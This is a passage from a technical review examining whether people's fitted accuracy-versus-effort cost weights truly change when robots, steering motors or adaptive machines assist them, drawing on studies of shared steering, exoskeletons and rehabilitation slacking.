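The data on real machine partners come from six drivers. Na and Cole's *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* (2021) recorded them in a driving simulator while an automated system intervened in the steering. It fitted the weights of the Nash model to each driver's steering and found that this model captured the trend of the measurements better than the classic model, which leaves the automation out. Their *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (2022) tested the difference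 for each driver and found that the Nash model fitted significantly better for three of them, while the two models fitted equally well for the other three.

This split may arise because some drivers anticipate the automation and others only react to it. Or all six may have behaved in much the same way, with the difference too small to detect in three of them. Either way, a researcher who applies one model to everyone risks mistaking differences in anticipation for differences in preference. By the table above, someone who ignores the machine will seem to care twice as much about accuracy as someone with the same weights who plays the Nash equilibrium.

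In a larger experiment, the estimate does include the machine. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, attached people's right wrists to a robotic exoskeleton carrying a one-kilogram load and had them follow a moving target. The robot continually estimated the person's cost function from recent data, assuming the two were at a Nash equilibrium, and used the estimate to plan its own torque. The weight on effort was fixed at 1, so the estimated weight on position error corresponds to *q*/*r*.

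In a first test of the estimator, ten people actively followed the target for one minute and let their wrist go passive for another. The estimated weight on position error rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds of active tracking and fell close to zero when they went passive. In a later experiment, 20 people worked with the robot at four assistance settings. At higher settings, the robot's cost function penalized the person's effort more and the robot's effort less. As assistance rose, people applied less torque, the robot applied more, and position error hardly changed. The estimated weight on position error also fell, although the estimates at the two lowest settings could not be told apart.

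If people's weights had stayed fixed and the estimator had modelled people correctly, the estimate should have stayed level. Because it fell, either people really did care less about accuracy relative to effort, or the model of how they dealt with the robot was wrong. The second possibility is serious, because a downward trend of the kind that q(1 − m) describes could also come from people who had learned to lead, leaving errors they knew the robot would remove, or from people who expected slightly more help than they got. Hafs and colleagues write of an "apparent" Nash equilibrium and doubt that people compute their actions as the controller does. The controller's predictions of human torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly from underestimation. The researchers attribute this to random variation in movement, which the model leaves out.

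One result does suggest that something about each person stayed the same. At the three lower settings, people with a high estimated weight at one setting tended to have a high weight at the others. This pattern did not hold at the highest setting, perhaps because the robot did so much that people had little opportunity to differ. The estimates could therefore be useful for comparing people at one moderate setting, even if they are misleading about how any one person changes between settings.

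### Known costs and adaptive machines

In all of these experiments the researchers had to guess what people wanted. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, avoided the problem by telling people what to minimise. Each participant moved a mouse or a finger from side to side and watched a black bar on a computer screen. The instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height depended on the participant's position *h* and on a number *m* that a machine chose and the participant couldn't see:

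cH = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

The machine had a cost of its own:

cM = ½m² + h² − hm

Neither formula ever changed. The two costs are partly in conflict. The person would do best with *h* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.7, which brings the bar to zero, while the machine would do best with both at zero. The person controls only *h*, so the lowest bar they can reach depends on how *m* responds. The researchers ran three experiments with different ways of choosing *m*, each with 20 people recruited online. The formulas give the person's best position for each rule:

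| Machine's rule | Person's best position *h* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* stays at −0.2 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| *m* = *h* | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| *m* ≈ 1.35*h* | 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| *m* ≈ 0.45*h* | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly took a small step in the direction that lowered its own cost, and the step size varied between trials. With a step size of zero, *m* stayed at −0.2, and the person's best response was also −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium. At the largest step size, the machine matched the person's position almost instantly, so *m* equalled *h*. A person trying to make the bar as small as possible should then settle at 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader.

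As the machine adapted faster, people's positions moved from the Nash value to the Stackelberg value. At the slowest rate, their positions differed significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value, and at the fastest rate they differed significantly from the Nash value but not from the Stackelberg value. Each 40-second trial started at a random position, and the software flipped left and right at random, which made the answer hard to memorise. People could behave as leaders without knowing anything about the machine, just by moving about and noticing where the bar was smallest.

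The second experiment let the machine learn how people responded to it. The machine ran pairs of trials, using rules that differed only by a constant, and compared the person's positions to estimate how far they moved when *m* moved. If the person moves L units for each unit of *m*, the machine's best rule has the slope (1 − 2L)/(1 − L). The machine adopted that rule, people adjusted, and the machine measured their response again, for ten rounds. In theory, this leads to a point where each side's expectation about the other is correct, with *m* at about 1.35 times *h*. The slopes of the machine's rules shifted significantly towards the predicted value. The positions also shifted, which favoured the person and disadvantaged the machine, but this shift was not statistically significant.

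The third experiment reversed that advantage. The machine again ran trials in pairs, but now it varied the slope of its rule slightly, checked which slope gave it the lower cost, and adjusted the slope in that direction. When the slope reaches 5/11, or about 0.45, the terms that would reward the person for moving left or right cancel out, and the bar is smallest at exactly zero, which is also the machine's optimum. People moved from 0.2 towards zero, and by the end the machine's cost did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value. The machine found a rule under which the best position for the person was also the best for the machine, without estimating anyone's cost function.

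The formula for the bar was the same throughout, and people's positions stayed close to those that minimised it under each rule. But an analyst who saw only the mouse positions would think that people wanted to be on the left, then on the right, then in the middle. That looks like a change of goal, whereas the steering example looked like a change of weights. Chasnov and colleagues describe a machine's rule as a constraint on the person's problem, so changing the rule moves the solution.

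Some of this support comes from tests that found no difference, which with only 20 people is weaker evidence than showing that the values are equal. The slopes in the third experiment also did not reach the predicted value. These gaps cast more doubt on how exactly people optimised than on whether their behaviour changed, which the first and third experiments show clearly. A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), found that how fast the AI adapts affects where the two players end up.

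The result is harder to extend to driving or rehabilitation. Chasnov and colleagues gave people a single objective and displayed it constantly, and moving a mouse takes almost no effort. A driver has to choose their own balance between accuracy and effort, with no display to remind them what it was before the motor came on. The experiments show that a partner can shift behaviour a long way while the objective stays fixed, but not whether people keep their own balance when nobody has prescribed one.

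## What did the direct comparison of manual and shared steering find?

Testing whether a partner changes how people balance accuracy against effort requires fitting the weights twice, once from steering alone and once from steering with help. Inga and colleagues did this in 2018 with the 42 volunteers and the motorised wheel from the first section. There seems to be no published replication, so the details of this experiment matter a good deal.

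### How the experiment worked

Each volunteer did the manual and shared runs in random order. The wheel behaved as if a spring pulled it back to the centre with 1.146 newton metres of torque per radian (about 57 degrees) of turn, so holding it off centre took constant effort.

The motor's controller followed the same rule for every volunteer. It repeatedly calculated the torques that would minimize a cost function over the next 50 time steps, assuming that the person would apply none. The cost function had the same form as the one fitted to the volunteers, with weights of 5 on squared error, 0 on squared speed and 1 on the motor's own squared torque.

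These weights made the help mild. Suppose the line stands still at one radian from the centre and nobody touches the wheel. Holding the wheel at an angle φ takes a torque of 1.146φ, so the controller's cost at each instant is

5(1 − φ)² + (1.146φ)²

This is lowest when φ is 0.79, so the motor alone would leave about a fifth of the distance to the line uncovered.

Inga and colleagues used the maximum-entropy method to estimate weights on error, speed and torque from about 15 seconds of each run. The 15 seconds started after three and a half minutes, so that people had time to get used to the wheel. Everyone followed the same stretch of line in both runs. For the shared run, the researchers added the motor's torque to the equation for the wheel so that the analysis did not treat people as if they were steering alone.

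### Nearly everyone changed in the same direction

The weight on speed came out as zero for every volunteer, so the researchers could compare only the ratio of the error weight to the torque weight. They tested whether this ratio differed between the runs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 42 people from the smallest change to the largest, then adds up the ranks separately for those whose ratio rose and those whose ratio fell. The two sums total 903, so each should be around 450 if the motor makes no systematic difference. The smaller sum was 3, well below the threshold of 195 for significance at the 0.1% level.

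If no two people tied, a sum of 3 means that either one person went against the trend, with the third-smallest change, or two people did, with the two smallest changes. The other 40 or 41 all moved the same way.

Such agreement is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment had no second manual run to show how much the ratio varies between runs, but ordinary variation would have raised the ratio for some people and lowered it for others. Practice and fatigue would have done the same, because the order of the runs was random.

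The test measures how consistent the change was, though, not its size. Inga and colleagues also didn't hypothesize a direction, and they base their conclusion only on the fact that the ratio differed. The task seems to affect the ratio too. The histograms for the two runs cover values from 0 to 14, whereas the ratios were between 14 and 29 for the five people in an earlier study by Inga and colleagues, who steered alone in a different version of the task.

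### Learning how the motor responds

The fit treats the motor's torque as a fixed signal that the person knows in advance and can't influence. But in the experiment, the motor's torque depended on the wheel's position. As a volunteer pushed the wheel closer to the line, the motor pushed less, which made the wheel harder to move. Control theory gives a reduction of √(1.146² + 5) − 1.146, or about 1.37 newton metres per radian, for this spring and these weights. Adding the spring's own 1.146 brings the total to 2.51 newton metres per radian, so extra torque from the person moved the wheel less than half as far as it would have in the manual run.

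Many volunteers could have noticed this after three and a half minutes. The table shows how it would change the fitted ratio of someone whose true ratio is always 5, when the line stays still at one radian. In each row, the fitted ratio is 1.146 times the person's torque divided by the remaining error.

| How the person steers | Person's torque | Motor's torque | Error left | Fitted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
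| Alone | 0.908 | 0 | 0.208 | 5.0 |
| With the motor, taking its torque as given | 0.332 | 0.727 | 0.076 | 5.0 |
| With the motor, having learned how it responds | 0.231 | 0.782 | 0.116 | 2.3 |

Like the leader in the previous section, the person in the last row appears to care less about accuracy than they actually do. The figure of 2.3 is only a rough guide, because the line in the experiment curved. But the effect would lower the ratio of everyone who learned how the motor responds, which could produce the near-unanimous shift the study found.

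This explanation works only if the ratio fell. If it rose, the most likely alternative is that people underestimated the motor. The previous section showed that this can make the fitted weight on error several times too large. Practice should have reduced such misjudgements before the analysed stretch began, but the experiment did not measure what people expected the motor to do.

Later evidence also counts against the way the 2018 model treats the partner. Inga Charaja notes that this model did slightly worse than a game model in the experiment with pairs of people at coupled wheels.

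### Errors that effort can't remove

The model treats all error as a choice to save effort, even when it comes from physical limits such as slow reactions. In the single correction used earlier, a person steering alone supplies 0.8 of the torque needed and leaves an error of 0.2, which gives a ratio of 4. Suppose more effort could not reduce that error. If a motor then does half of the person's work, they supply 0.4 and still leave an error of 0.2. The fitted ratio drops to 2, even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

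Inga and colleagues plot the recordings of one volunteer, who followed the line about equally well in both runs but applied clearly different torque. If a person's weights stay fixed and nothing limits their accuracy, help should reduce both their error and their work. Similar tracking could therefore mean that this volunteer had come to care less about accuracy, or that they were already about as accurate as they could be.

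### Torque that nobody measured

As in their study of five people, Inga and colleagues had no torque sensor, so they calculated torque from the wheel's movement. In the shared run, they also had to subtract the torque that the controller had commanded, so an error in the motor's torque would affect the results of that run but not the manual one.

If the controller commands twice as much torque as the person applies, but the motor delivers 10% less than commanded, the calculation attributes the shortfall to the person, and their torque appears 20% smaller than it was. Every volunteer used the same equipment, so such a fault would also shift everyone's ratio in the same direction.

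The experiment shows that the effective objective, as this model defines it, differed systematically between steering alone and steering with this motor, but it can't show whether people had changed the balance they wanted between accuracy and effort. A further experiment could test this better by replaying a recorded torque through the motor instead of letting the motor react to the wheel. The wheel would then be exactly as stiff as in the manual run, and people would have no motor response to learn. A torque sensor would solve the measurement problem.

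### The failed prediction

Inga and colleagues give further evidence from one volunteer, whose recordings they plot. The weights from the manual run gave roughly the right wheel movements in both conditions but the wrong torque in the shared run. The weights fitted to the shared run reproduced the torque in that run.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds. It covers one person out of 42, and the researchers tested the weights from the shared run on the same 15 seconds they had fitted them to, which gave those weights an advantage. The plot also shows only one simulated run for each set of weights, so the researchers appear to have used the manual weights to predict torque for steering without help, then compared that prediction with torque from the shared run. If so, the prediction would have failed even for someone whose weights had stayed the same, because a person needs to apply less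 torque when the motor helps. A fair test would keep the manual weights and include the motor's torque in the simulation.

The researchers conclude that engineers should design an assistant around weights fitted while people are using it. This is reasonable advice for predicting how people will steer with that assistant, whatever caused the shift. Even if the weights partly reflect how people expect one motor to behave, they may still predict people's torque with that motor. But they would be a poor guide to how the same people would steer with a different motor, and a worse guide to what they want.

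### Models in which drivers can yield or resist

The 2018 cost function has no term for giving way to the motor or pushing back against it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, fitted a model that does. Fourteen men drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h, with and without haptic guidance, and tried to stay in the centre of the lane. Unlike the 2018 wheel, this one had a torque sensor. Leaving out a short muscle delay, the model gives the driver's torque as

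T = K₁·φ* + K₂·(φ* − φ) − K₃·G

φ* is the wheel angle the driver is aiming for, φ is the actual angle and G is the guidance torque. K₁ sets how hard the driver steers towards the target angle, and K₂ represents a reflex that resists disturbances. K₃ runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the driver offsets the guidance completely, so the wheel turns as it would without guidance. At 0, the driver lets the guidance add to their own steering, which Wang and colleagues interpret as relying on it.

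For most drivers, K₁ was lower with guidance than without, so they steered less forcefully. The fall in K₁ tended to go with a low K₃, which suggests that drivers who trusted the guidance reduced their own effort. However, the fitting procedure could also produce this pattern. When the guidance pushes the right way, a lower K₁ and a higher K₃ both reduce the torque that the model predicts, so a fit that attributes more of the reduction to one attributes less to the other.

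The model also matched drivers' torque less well with guidance (69% on average) than without it (76%). If the 2018 model also fit worse with guidance, part of the change in its weights may simply reflect that worse fit. A close match to torque doesn't guarantee a good model either. When Wang and colleagues fitted their model to torque alone, it matched torque better, but the simulated car could no longer follow the road properly.

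These drivers also tended to cut corners, although they were told to keep to the centre. A model that measures error from the centre line will describe such a driver inaccurately, and guidance that pulls the car back towards that line could change how inaccurate the model is.

Two related papers describe adaptation to guidance as a change in what the driver believes about the wheel. *Towards a Driver Model to Clarify Cooperation Between Drivers and Haptic Guidance* assumes that drivers have an internal model of the steering's compliance, meaning how far the wheel turns for a given torque. They can adjust this internal model when guidance is on and also correct directly for the forces they feel. The resulting driver model represented people's steering well with and without guidance.

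In *Driver Model Validation through Interaction with Varying Levels of Haptic Guidance*, Zhao, Pano and colleagues then let a driver model steer the simulator together with the guidance system. They could adapt the model to different levels of guidance by changing only the gain of its internal model of compliance. This fits well with the calculation above, in which the 2018 motor more than halved the wheel's compliance. Both papers show that a change in beliefs can be enough to explain the behaviour, but they don't rule out a change in objective, because neither compares its model with one in which the driver's weights change.

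### Walking with a robotic knee

Outside steering, few studies have fitted objectives under two conditions with a machine partner. Hafs and colleagues did something similar with their wrist exoskeleton, but compared different amounts of assistance.

*Inferring Human-Robot Performance Objectives During Locomotion* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) compared walking with and without visual feedback. Three people without disabilities wore a robotic knee on an adapter and walked on a treadmill at 0.6 metres per second. In one condition, a screen compared their standing time on the robotic leg with a target they had chosen. The robot was active in both conditions, and the researchers tuned its controller separately for each.

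The cost function weighted two errors, one in the knee's peak angle and one in the timing of that peak. The table shows how the accumulated errors and the ratio of the angle weight to the timing weight changed when the screen was on.

| Wearer | Angle error | Timing error | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −64.5% | −38.3% | −41.9% |
| 2 | −32.7% | −41.5% | −29.2% |
| 3 | −34.8% | −32.8% | −27.5% |

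Timing gained importance relative to angle for all three, as one might expect when people watch a display about timing. But Liu and colleagues describe the result as a collective objective of the person and the robot, and we can't tell from the knee's movement alone how much each contributed to the change. Their method also chooses the weights that make the recorded walking score as far below the target walking as possible. An error that stays large can therefore receive a large weight, even if the wearer doesn't care about it.

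Liu and colleagues also ran computer simulations to check that a second method, based on inverse optimal control, could detect a difference in behaviour. They changed the damping of the robotic knee and adjusted the control so that errors died away in the same way as before. When they raised the damping coefficient from 0.08 to 0.14 for one simulated walker, the ratio of the weights fell by 45.7%. For another, a change from 0.11 to 0.107 reduced the ratio by 3.2%. The larger shift exceeds any measured in people, although a simulated walker has no preferences that could have changed.

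## Does a cost measured without help predict behaviour with help?

A researcher can fit the weights once, on people acting alone, and use them to predict what people will do with the machine. This transfer test is stricter than fitting weights in both conditions and comparing them, because the weights aren't refitted to the second recording. Two separate fits nearly always give different weights, even when one set would describe both recordings about equally well.

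Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, point out that any recorded movement is optimal under a cost function that penalises every departure from it. Such a function fits the recording perfectly but does not predict movement in a new situation.

How much a successful prediction proves depends on what it is compared with. If the cost function measured without help predicts better than crude rules, such as "people carry on exactly as before" or "people leave everything to the machine", it still carries some information. A tougher test is to compare its weights with weights fitted to one part of the assisted run, using both to predict another part. If the old weights predict almost as well, little can have changed. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a changed objective, a wrong model of the machine,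 a missing feature or too little practice.

### Getting ahead of a slow robot

*The value of time in the invigoration of human movements* (Verdel, Bruneau and colleagues, 2023) reports a transfer test with a robotic exoskeleton. Twelve people wore it on one arm and pointed at targets on a screen by raising and lowering the forearm. In the first session, the robot gave no help and only compensated for its own mechanics. People moved at their preferred pace over four distances, from 8.75 to 35 degrees of elbow rotation.

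The cost function had one term for effort and one for time:

C = ∫ u(t)² dt + ∫ g(t) dt

Here *u* is the rate at which the person's torque changes, *g* is the cost of each further instant, and both integrals run from the start of the movement to its end. Moving more slowly lowers the first term and raises the second. If a person takes one second over a movement, the effort they would save by taking slightly longer must equal the cost of the extra time, or they would have chosen a different pace. Calculating this saving for each distance gives *g* at the durations people chose. Verdel and colleagues did this for the group's average durations and fitted an S-shaped curve to extend *g* to durations outside that range.

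In the second session, the robot moved the forearm along a smooth path lasting one, two, four or six times the person's preferred duration. On the way up, people could stay passive and still reach the target exactly. If they got ahead of the robot, it stopped lifting and resisted them, more strongly the further they exceeded its planned speed. On the way down, they could get ahead just by letting the arm's weight rest on the robot.

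The cost function from the first session correctly predicted that people would work to save time on the way up and do almost nothing on the way down. When the robot was slowest, people put an average of 7.05 joules into a 35-degree lift, about five times the 1.42 joules needed just to raise the forearm that far. Over the same distance downwards, they supplied about 1.14 joules whatever the robot's speed, which is close to what the forearm's weight supplies by itself. People chose to work on the way up even though slacking, a gradual reduction of effort when a machine keeps the error small, would not have made them less accurate.

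Verdel and colleagues compared the prediction with two simpler strategies, following the robot and keeping to the usual pace. The reported averages for work and work per second imply that a 35-degree lift took roughly 1.2 seconds at people's usual pace, and 1.6 seconds or a little more with the slowest robot. Following that robot would have taken about seven seconds, about four times as long as people took with it. It would also have produced a force in the wrong direction, because a passive arm weighs down on the robot instead of pushing it up. Keeping to the usual pace would have required about 12 joules, 70% more than people supplied.

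The transferred cost function predicted duration, peak force and work more accurately than either strategy, except for the duration of downward movements of 17.5 degrees, which it slightly overestimated. The researchers suspect that mechanical effects of the exoskeleton, which matter more in short movements, caused this error.

This is good evidence that one balance between time and effort can hold across very different physical conditions, at least for the average of a group, but weaker evidence about sharing work with a machine. On the way up, the robot stopped helping as soon as someone got ahead of it, so the simulations of the three slower settings included only its resistance and not its lifting torque. The model therefore predicted when people would give up help and how hard they would then push against the robot. The robot also guaranteed a hit, so nobody had to weigh effort against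 accuracy, which is the balance the steering studies measured.

It is also unclear what the cost of time represents. Verdel and colleagues note that people could finish the experiment sooner by moving faster. The wish to leave would have been present in both sessions, so it could make the prediction succeed even if the measured cost is a poor guide to how the same people value time elsewhere.

### New dynamics, same costs

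Verdel, Bastide and colleagues (2023), in *Reoptimization of single-joint motor patterns to non-Earth gravity torques*, used the same type of exoskeleton to change the effect of gravity on the forearm. Across three experiments with 61 people, the exoskeleton imitated normal gravity, weightlessness, gravity that pulled the arm upwards, and levels in between. When gravity pulled upwards, people started an upward movement by relaxing the muscles that had been holding the arm down, just as they normally start a downward movement by relaxing the muscles that hold it up.

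Ten of the participants moved under 11 levels of gravity. The model's cost function added mechanical work to a measure of jerkiness, with a single weight, β, balancing the two. The researchers compared when speed peaked in the model's movements and in people's. With one value of β for all 11 levels, the average error was 0.68% of the movement's duration for upward movements and 1.5% for downward ones. Choosing β for upward movements alone reduced the upward error only to 0.67%.

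However, Verdel and colleagues chose β to fit all the gravity levels together. Fitting one cost function to many conditions is less demanding than a transfer test, in which they would have estimated β in normal gravity and applied it unchanged to the other levels. They also did not fit β separately at each level, which would have shown how much accuracy was lost by using a single value. Their value is close to the one that earlier studies found for shoulder movements, which gives it some independent support.

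In *Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization*, Izawa, Rane and colleagues (2008) offer a general account of how behaviour can change while costs stay constant. People gradually improve at reaching for a target while a robot pushes their hand sideways. Izawa and colleagues propose that people learn how the new environment responds to their actions, then look for the movement that best balances success and effort. Many researchers had assumed instead that people learn to cancel the push and return to their original straight path.

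The two accounts predict different paths. If the sideways force grows with the hand's speed, the best path bends slightly into the force while the hand is still slow, then lets the force bring the hand back. In the researchers' simulation, this took about 16% less total force than a straight path. If the strength of the force varies unpredictably, bending into it becomes risky, and the best plan is to move faster at first, leaving time to approach the target slowly.

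In the first experiment, 28 people practised for three days, half with a constant force and half with a varying one. Those with the constant force curved their paths into it. Those with the varying force gradually stopped doing so, and their peak speed was higher. The varying-force group then did 50 final trials with the constant force, but still moved differently from the group that had practised with it. The groups had learned to expect different forces, but an analyst who fitted a cost function to each group's final trials could easily have concluded that they had different preferences.

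These experiments tested whether group averages moved in the predicted direction, not whether each person kept the same weights. A later paper, *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?* (Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon, 2022), also questions the mechanism. In its experiment, 22 people practised against a sideways force that was removed without warning on some trials. If they had replanned the whole movement for the force, their path without it should have been roughly a mirror image of their path when the force first surprised them. Some people showed part of this pattern, but nobody matched the model's prediction.

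Moullet and colleagues suggest that people instead aim at a shifted target, as an archer aims upwind. If so, the person still wants to hit the visible target, but an analyst who measures error from it will misread the movement.

People may also need time to replan. Orban de Xivry (2013), in *Trial-to-Trial Reoptimization of Motor Behavior Due to Changes in Task Demands*, had people reach for targets that were either 0.5 or 8 centimetres wide while a robot sometimes forced the hand two centimetres to one side. How much people resisted the robot depended strongly on the target's width when the width stayed the same for a block of trials, but not when it changed at random from trial to trial. Similarly, if a machine keeps changing how much it assists, people may keep using plans suited to an earlier level of assistance. A transfer test should therefore hold the assistance constant until people's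 behaviour settles.

Two other papers argue that learning new dynamics does not fully explain how people adapt. *Hierarchical motor adaptations negotiate failures during force field learning* (2021) reports that the model of Izawa and colleagues could explain steady improvement in one kind of force field, but not the uneven course of learning in another. The researchers had to add a process that changes the movement plan in response to errors at the target. *Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning* (2025) argues that, in whole-body movement, a higher level of control sets the cost function, taking the risk of injury into account. On that view, a machine that makes a task safer could change the costs as well as the dynamics.

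### A test that people and model both half passed

Berniker and colleagues tested more directly whether cost functions stay the same. They fitted a cost function to each of eight people and used it to predict that person's behaviour in harder conditions. The participants had no partner, so the experiment tested whether costs stay the same under new dynamics but didn't test the effect of help.

The participants pushed or pulled a fixed handle to steer a virtual mass up or down as it crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds. They earned more points if it finished closer to a target at mid-height. In the harder versions, the midline was the edge of a cliff. If the mass fell below it, a force of 65 newtons pulled it further down, and people had to push hard to recover. Two of these versions also added random disturbances, small in one and large in the other.

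The cost function had weights on position, speed, force and the rate at which force changed. The scoring rule fixed the weight on the final position, and the researchers fitted the remaining parameters to each person's behaviour in the version with no cliff. They then compared each person with the model on four measures: the greatest height above the midline, the average height, and the peak force in each direction. The eight people gave 32 comparisons per version. The table gives group averages for two of the measures.

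| Version | Greatest height, people (cm) | Greatest height, model (cm) | Peak downward force, people (N) | Peak downward force, model (N) | Comparisons that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff (used for fitting) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 19 of 32 |
| Cliff | 2.6 | 3.1 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 25 of 32 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 7.0 | 8.9 | 49.9 | 39.1 | 29 of 32 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 10.0 | 11.7 | 59.5 | 51.8 | 27 of 32 |

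The model correctly predicted that people would keep further from the edge and use more force as the disturbances grew. But it overestimated their distance from the edge and underestimated their downward force throughout. Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out a constant sense of effort.

In the version used to fit it (the first row of the table), the model already differed from people on 19 of 32 comparisons and predicted about half the downward force they applied. Most of the mismatch in the harder versions may therefore come from a cost function with the wrong form. The six to ten additional differences in those versions are the only sign that the fit got worse in transfer, and changed dynamics, too little practice or changed costs could each explain them.

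The test was also strict, because the researchers compared up to 200 trials per person with 5,000 simulated trials, enough to make even small differences statistically significant. The exoskeleton model of time and effort might have failed this test too, since Verdel and colleagues checked only whether it came closer than two extreme strategies.

### Partners who didn't know they had one

*How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* (2026) tests whether costs measured when people move alone predict how they move with a partner. Twenty people first made wrist movements alone at their preferred pace. The researchers then connected them in pairs through two wrist robots that acted like an elastic band between their hands, and told them only that the robot would help. One person realised that the partner was human, while most thought it was a version of themselves or a somewhat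 random robot. The experiment is therefore closer to working with a machine than its title suggests.

Without added resistance, connected people moved faster than either partner had moved alone. For the furthest target, the slower partners typically took 30% less time than they had alone, and the faster ones took 20% less. Their solo costs cannot explain this, because if both partners adopted the faster one's pace, the faster partner would save no time.

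The researchers kept the effort cost and the faster partners' cost of time from the solo session, and added a penalty for unpredictable changes in the force between the partners. Those changes come from uncertainty about when the slower partner will finish. They build up during a movement, so the penalty favours moving faster. The researchers gave the penalty the same weight for all 30 combinations of distance, resistance and band stiffness. The typical error in predicted duration was 29 milliseconds with the looser band and 51 milliseconds with the stiffer one.

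A much simpler rule, that pairs move at the faster partner's solo pace, had errors of 35 and 38 milliseconds. The full model was slightly more accurate with one band and less accurate with the other. It also reproduces patterns that the simple rule misses, including the extra speed without resistance. But the researchers devised the model after seeing those patterns, so reproducing them is weaker evidence for it than predicting them in advance would have been.

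The added penalty also shows a limit of transfer tests. Like a driver's dislike of a wheel that pushes back, it can't be measured while people act alone. If the model is right, the costs measured without help still apply but are incomplete, so the transfer test fails even though what people want hasn't changed.

One result suggests that the old costs changed. When people returned to working alone, the slower partners moved faster than before throughout the final block of 100 movements, while the faster partners showed no average change. No group practised alone for the same time, so practice may have sped everyone up. The researchers also chose the "slow" group by its speed in one block, and people picked for an unusually slow block tend to be closer to average later. These two effects could make the slower partners faster and leave the faster ones about the same. They would not explain why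 the faster partners' final speed ranking correlated with their partners' original speeds, though that correlation comes from only ten pairs.

### Why weights can differ and still predict

Verdel and colleagues predicted behaviour successfully, while Inga and colleagues found that weights shifted for nearly all participants at the motorised wheel. These results don't contradict each other, partly because a cost function can lose accuracy and still predict better than crude alternatives.

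In the single steering correction from earlier, suppose the machine removes half the error and the person's *q*/*r* really falls from 4 to 2 when it is on. The person will supply a torque of 0.33e, while the old ratio predicts 0.40e, which is 20% too high. Assuming that they carry on as before would predict 0.80e, and assuming that they leave the correction to the machine would predict zero. The old cost function's prediction is much closer than either of these, even though the ratio has halved. A researcher who fits the two conditions separately will therefore find a large change in weights, even though the same data pass the transfer test.

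The two experiments also measured different trade-offs. With the exoskeleton, people chose how long to take and the robot handled accuracy. With the wheel, the moving line set the pace and people traded accuracy against torque. Someone could keep the same balance between time and effort while caring less about small errors, or the reverse.

The models of the machine differed too. The exoskeleton simulation included how the robot's resistance grew as people sped up, but the steering analysis left out the motor's response to the wheel. As the previous section showed, that omission alone might explain the shift in weights. The transfer results make this explanation more plausible, since people adjusted to new dynamics in ways that constant costs predict reasonably well. But they can't establish it, because none of these experiments tested the balance between accuracy and effort with a machine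 that was actually helping.

The steering recordings might allow such a test, because the published fits used only a small part of each run. A researcher could fit weights to the manual run, simulate a person who knows how the motor responds, and predict the torque in a stretch of the shared run. A tougher test would compare this prediction with one from weights fitted to a different stretch of the shared run. If the shared-run weights predicted the torque no better than the manual weights, there would be little reason to think the motor had changed the balance people wanted.

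## What do people do with the effort and safety that assistance saves?

When a machine does part of a task, the person can work less, aim for greater accuracy, or take on more, for example by driving faster. Rehabilitation researchers have mostly studied people who work less, and traffic researchers have studied drivers who speed up. Both worry about these responses, because a patient who leaves the lifting to a robot may recover less, and a faster driver loses some of the safety that the assistance provided. Either change in behaviour can happen without a change in the person's cost function.

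### Why effort fades when a robot keeps errors small

Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, describes slacking as slow and automatic. The usual explanation, proposed by Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues (2007) in *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, is that people choose each movement to minimise a weighted sum of error and effort, looking only one movement ahead.

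Suppose a patient repeatedly raises an arm to a target height, and that without any effort the arm would end up one unit too low. On attempt *i*, the patient's force makes up uᵢ of the gap and the robot's force makes up aᵢ, which leaves an error eᵢ = 1 − uᵢ − aᵢ. The patient expects the robot to do the same next time. If they change their own force to uᵢ₊₁, they therefore expect an error of eᵢ + uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁, and they choose the force that minimises

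J = q(eᵢ + uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)² + r·uᵢ₊₁²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule

uᵢ₊₁ = f·uᵢ + g·eᵢ, with f = g = q/(q + r)

The factor *f* is below 1 whenever the cost function gives any weight to effort, so the patient applies slightly less force after an attempt with no error. With *q* at 4 and *r* at 1, the force falls by a fifth after each such attempt.

At that rate effort would almost disappear within a dozen attempts. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007) describe a cost function that also penalises changes in effort, which makes people adjust more slowly. Adding s(uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ)² to J changes *f* to (q + s)/(q + r + s) and *g* to q/(q + r + s). When *s* is 15, *f* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.2.

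Working alone, this patient settles at a force of 0.80 and an error of 0.20. The table shows what happens if a robot then starts adding just enough force to keep the error at 0.02.

| Attempts since the robot started | Patient's force | Robot's force | Patient's force divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 6.8 |
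| Settled | 0.08 | 0.90 | 4 |

The patient ends up supplying a tenth of their original force, although *q*, *r* and *s* never change. The last column shows the *q*/*r* an analyst would estimate by assuming that each attempt was already the patient's best response. This estimate falls from 40 to 4, as if the patient were losing interest, and matches the true ratio only once the patient has stopped adjusting.

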